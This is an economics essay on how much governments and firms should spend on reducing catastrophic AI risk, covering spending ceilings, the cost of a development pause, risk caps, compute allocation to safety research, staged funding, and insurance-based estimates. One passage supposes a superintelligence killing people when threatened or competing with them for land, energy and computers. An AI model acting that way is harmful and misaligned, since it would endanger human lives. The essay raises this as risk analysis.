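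Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk either. Economists can still put a ceiling on spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a result that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002 for computer security. Under broad assumptions about diminishing returns, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss it protects against, because the last part of any risk is the most expensive to remove.

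In Jones's formula, safety spending has diminishing returns that limit the best budget, however effective the spending is. In his baseline, eliminating the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP, so the best total budget is at most 22% of a year's GDP, or 2.2% a year for ten years. An official who knew nothing about how productive safety research is could therefore reject spending 15.8% of GDP a year on a 1% risk, but could not tell whether the right figure was 2% or zero.

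### Who does the work, and who pays

If a safety researcher and her equipment cost $1 million a year, $290 billion would fund 290,000 researchers for a year. No field could recruit and train that many people within a few years. Companies can shift computing power to safety research much faster, because the chips already exist and do other work. Gan reports an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that today's AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. But people still have to decide whether the results are right. Safety research can also make models more capable, so spending labelled as safety may not make AI safer.

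Free riding between countries, which Chevalier also raised, is a separate obstacle. A 2026 Australian Treasury paper on extinction risk argues that governments underinvest both because of free riding and because many of the people who would benefit haven't been born. In Shulman and Thornley's example, Americans make up less than 4% of the expected lives saved, but the United States is large and rich enough to gain even if it pays the full cost. A country with the same income per person and a tenth of the population would get only about $65 billion in benefits from the same $400 billion of spending.

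Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the cost. The $1 trillion measure that is too expensive for one country would save at least five million lives, at a cost of at most $200,000 each, which a coalition of rich countries should be glad to pay. Their calculation shows that an agreement would be worthwhile, but reaching one is a diplomatic problem that a better estimate of the benefits won't solve.

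### When prevention means going slower

Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones present his paper, doubts that a safety budget could buy much. He argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the danger from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically. He thinks this will not happen, because AI is worth too much. He finds some comfort in that value, because he thinks a superintelligence would kill people only if it felt threatened by them, and people are unlikely to threaten something so valuable.

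This reassurance holds only if self-defence is the AI's sole motive. An AI that wanted the same land, energy or computers as people could harm them without feeling threatened. Gans's point about slowing down is stronger, but recent events count against it. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have urged a slowdown, and that OpenAI announced in September that it would pause training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns. A company can evidently stop for a while despite the money at stake. It is still unknown whether all the leading companies would stop together, and for long enough.

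In Platypus Economics on 28 September 2026, Justin Wolfers defended accepting a slowdown. His producer asked whether adding guardrails would mean losing the American economy's bet on AI, and Wolfers replied that people should get more comfortable with losing it. He estimates that the investment so far equals only a year or two of GDP growth, while the gains and losses from powerful AI could run to quadrillions of dollars.

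He is right that money already spent is a poor reason to keep going. But if AI can bring gains as large as he describes, the main cost of a slowdown is the delay in those gains. A fair test has to compare the reduction in risk with the growth people would give up.

### What a one-year pause has to achieve

Suppose AI is about to raise consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year, and a pause delays this by one year. Consumption at every later date is then about 8% lower than it would have been. Over 40 years, counting every year equally, people lose about 3.2 years of consumption (8% of 40). If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, as in Jones's calculation, the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 1.8 percentage points (3.2/180).

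This calculation uses log utility and assumes that the whole economy is delayed for the full year, that growth would otherwise have jumped at once, and that everyone shares in the boom. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.8 |
| The delay lasts two years | 3.5 |
| Growth would have been 15% | 2.9 |
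| AI adds 20% to output once, and growth stays at 2% | 0.1 |
| Later years of consumption count for 3% less each year | 1.0 |
| Extinction also costs people the boom they would have lived through | 1.3 |
| η = 2 instead of log utility | 0.4 |
| AI would also halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year | 2.3 |
| η = 2, and AI would halve the death rate | 0.9 |

Medical progress adds half a point because a year's delay would let an extra 0.5% of the population die of ordinary causes. With η at 2, these deaths outweigh all the lost consumption. This estimate is probably too high, since most of those people would be old and AI would take time to produce new treatments. Medical progress is still the best argument against a pause for anyone who thinks people in rich countries already have most of what money can buy.

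The effect of giving more weight to future people depends on the utility function. Suppose one future generation also counts, as in Jones's variant, making extinction three times as bad. With log utility, the required cut stays at 1.8 points because the new generation also loses 8% of its consumption every year of its life. With η at 2, the required cut falls from 0.4 points to 0.15 because the new generation is so rich that the loss hardly matters to it.

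In September 2026 Amodei argued that slowing the growth of AI's capabilities could give safety research and testing another year or two, according to Gan. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) reports his prediction that US growth will rise to between 10% and 15% a year. With log utility, a delay of one to two years at those growth rates would have to cut the risk by between 1.8 and 5.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the total risk is 10%, the delay would have to remove roughly a fifth to a half of it. If the total is 1%, even removing all of it would not justify the delay.

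The same article calls Amodei's prediction an illusion and argues that total output would rise by only 20% even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking. On this view, a year's delay costs very little, and a cut in risk of 0.1 points would justify it. But people who doubt the boom often doubt the danger too, so they may not expect a delay to reduce risk even that much.

A slowdown could cost less than in the example, because businesses could go on adopting existing models while AI companies held back new ones. But it might not make anyone safer. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having a given model in use. A pause only postpones the danger from training, and the danger from use continues during the pause. The extra time lowers the total risk only if people use it to learn how to make later models safer.

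### A risk limit met at least cost

A government could avoid putting a price on extinction by choosing the highest risk it will accept and then looking for the cheapest way to stay below it. Climate policy works like this when governments set a temperature limit and economists calculate the cheapest way to meet it. For AI, the AI Futures Project suggests capping the existential risk that each leading company may impose, for example at 1% a month, and having outside assessors judge the risk.

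That cap allows more risk than it seems to. A company that stayed at the limit for a year would create an 11% chance of catastrophe, and five such companies would create a 45% chance if their risks were independent. In Jones's model with η at 2, a boom of 10% growth justifies a total risk of only 4.9%. A risk limit therefore still depends on a judgement about how much safety is worth, and officials should compare that judgement with other safety rules before adopting the limit.

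Gan works out what it would take to meet a limit of about this size while delaying no stage of AI development by more than 12 months, so that a rival doesn't overtake. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the delay allows 30 in total. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take just over 17 months if a company used all its compute for safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet the limit without exceeding the 12-month delay.

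Gan proposes a policy of learning first, in which the company puts all its compute into safety research for a while, then follows its original development path. Because its compute doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute to develop models at the original speed, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. In a version designed for weak safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services, including everything in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a learning period of 7.5 months is enough, and customers lose 4.1%.

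A company could also free up resources for safety by serving its customers less, which involves no delay. In Gan's version of the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, customers give up services worth about two months of the 18-month period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%.

These results answer part of Gans's objection because they put a cost on rules and delays, just as others put a cost on purchases. The answer is only as reliable as the assumption about how productive safety research is. Assessors would also have to measure a company's monthly risk of catastrophe, which nobody yet knows how to do.

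### Spending in stages

When the effect of a programme is unknown, a government can pay to find out before committing the full amount. Suppose a safety programme costs $300 billion and has a 20% chance of working. If it works, it is worth $1 trillion, and otherwise nothing. The expected benefit is $200 billion, which is less than the cost. But if a $10 billion pilot would show whether the programme works, the government should run the pilot and fund the full programme only if the pilot succeeds. The expected gain is then $130 billion (20% of $700 billion, minus the $10 billion).

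Governments can also apply this to the pace of development. Gan cites Koh and Sanguanmoo, who found that adjusting a speed limit as evidence arrives gives the best guarantee against the worst case.

Early safety research may be the most valuable, which is a problem for funding it in stages. In Gan's model, knowledge gained early protects every later AI model, so a company should spend more of its safety compute near the start. Gan also finds that a company loses little by fixing a constant rule before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the research also makes AI more capable. A government that starts small and waits several years for results could miss the period when the money would do the most good. Funding in stages suits AI only if each stage is short and produces evidence that would change the next decision, such as whether a method that controls today's AI models still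 works on stronger ones.

### Getting insurers to estimate the damage

Insurance could supply some of the missing evidence, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, but at present they will take on very little AI risk. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, while AI companies may face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic has warned investors that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

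*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government ask insurers for estimates even where they sell no cover. The proposal is modelled on the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001 to share extreme losses with private insurers. Once a year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and most insurers that sell the relevant cover must calculate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider at about the same time. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, were more than $240 billion.

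The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI, with scenarios such as a financial meltdown or the collapse of infrastructure. They expect that having to calculate losses would make people take the least plausible disasters less seriously, and that writing the scenarios would help people think of precautions. They answer the objection that nobody can insure against something so unfamiliar by saying that people made the same claim about terrorism in 2001.

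Terrorism may be an easier case than AI. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the terrorism programme was not designed for the features of cyber risk and recommends a separate federal scheme. AI failures share some of those features, since one fault can affect many customers at once. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could build up across different kinds of insurance. It also finds that most AI incidents so far involve misinformation and that most lawsuits concern intellectual property, so insurers' records contain little about catastrophes.

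The exercise would also leave out the most disputed number, the chance that a scenario will happen, because insurers would estimate only the damage if it did. A market could provide some information about that chance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. If investors accepted an extra 6% a year for a bond that an AI disaster would wipe out, they would presumably put the chance of that disaster below about 6% a year.

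Together, loss estimates and bond prices could help a government set a budget for disasters that most people survive. They would provide almost no information about extinction, for the same reason that share prices don't.
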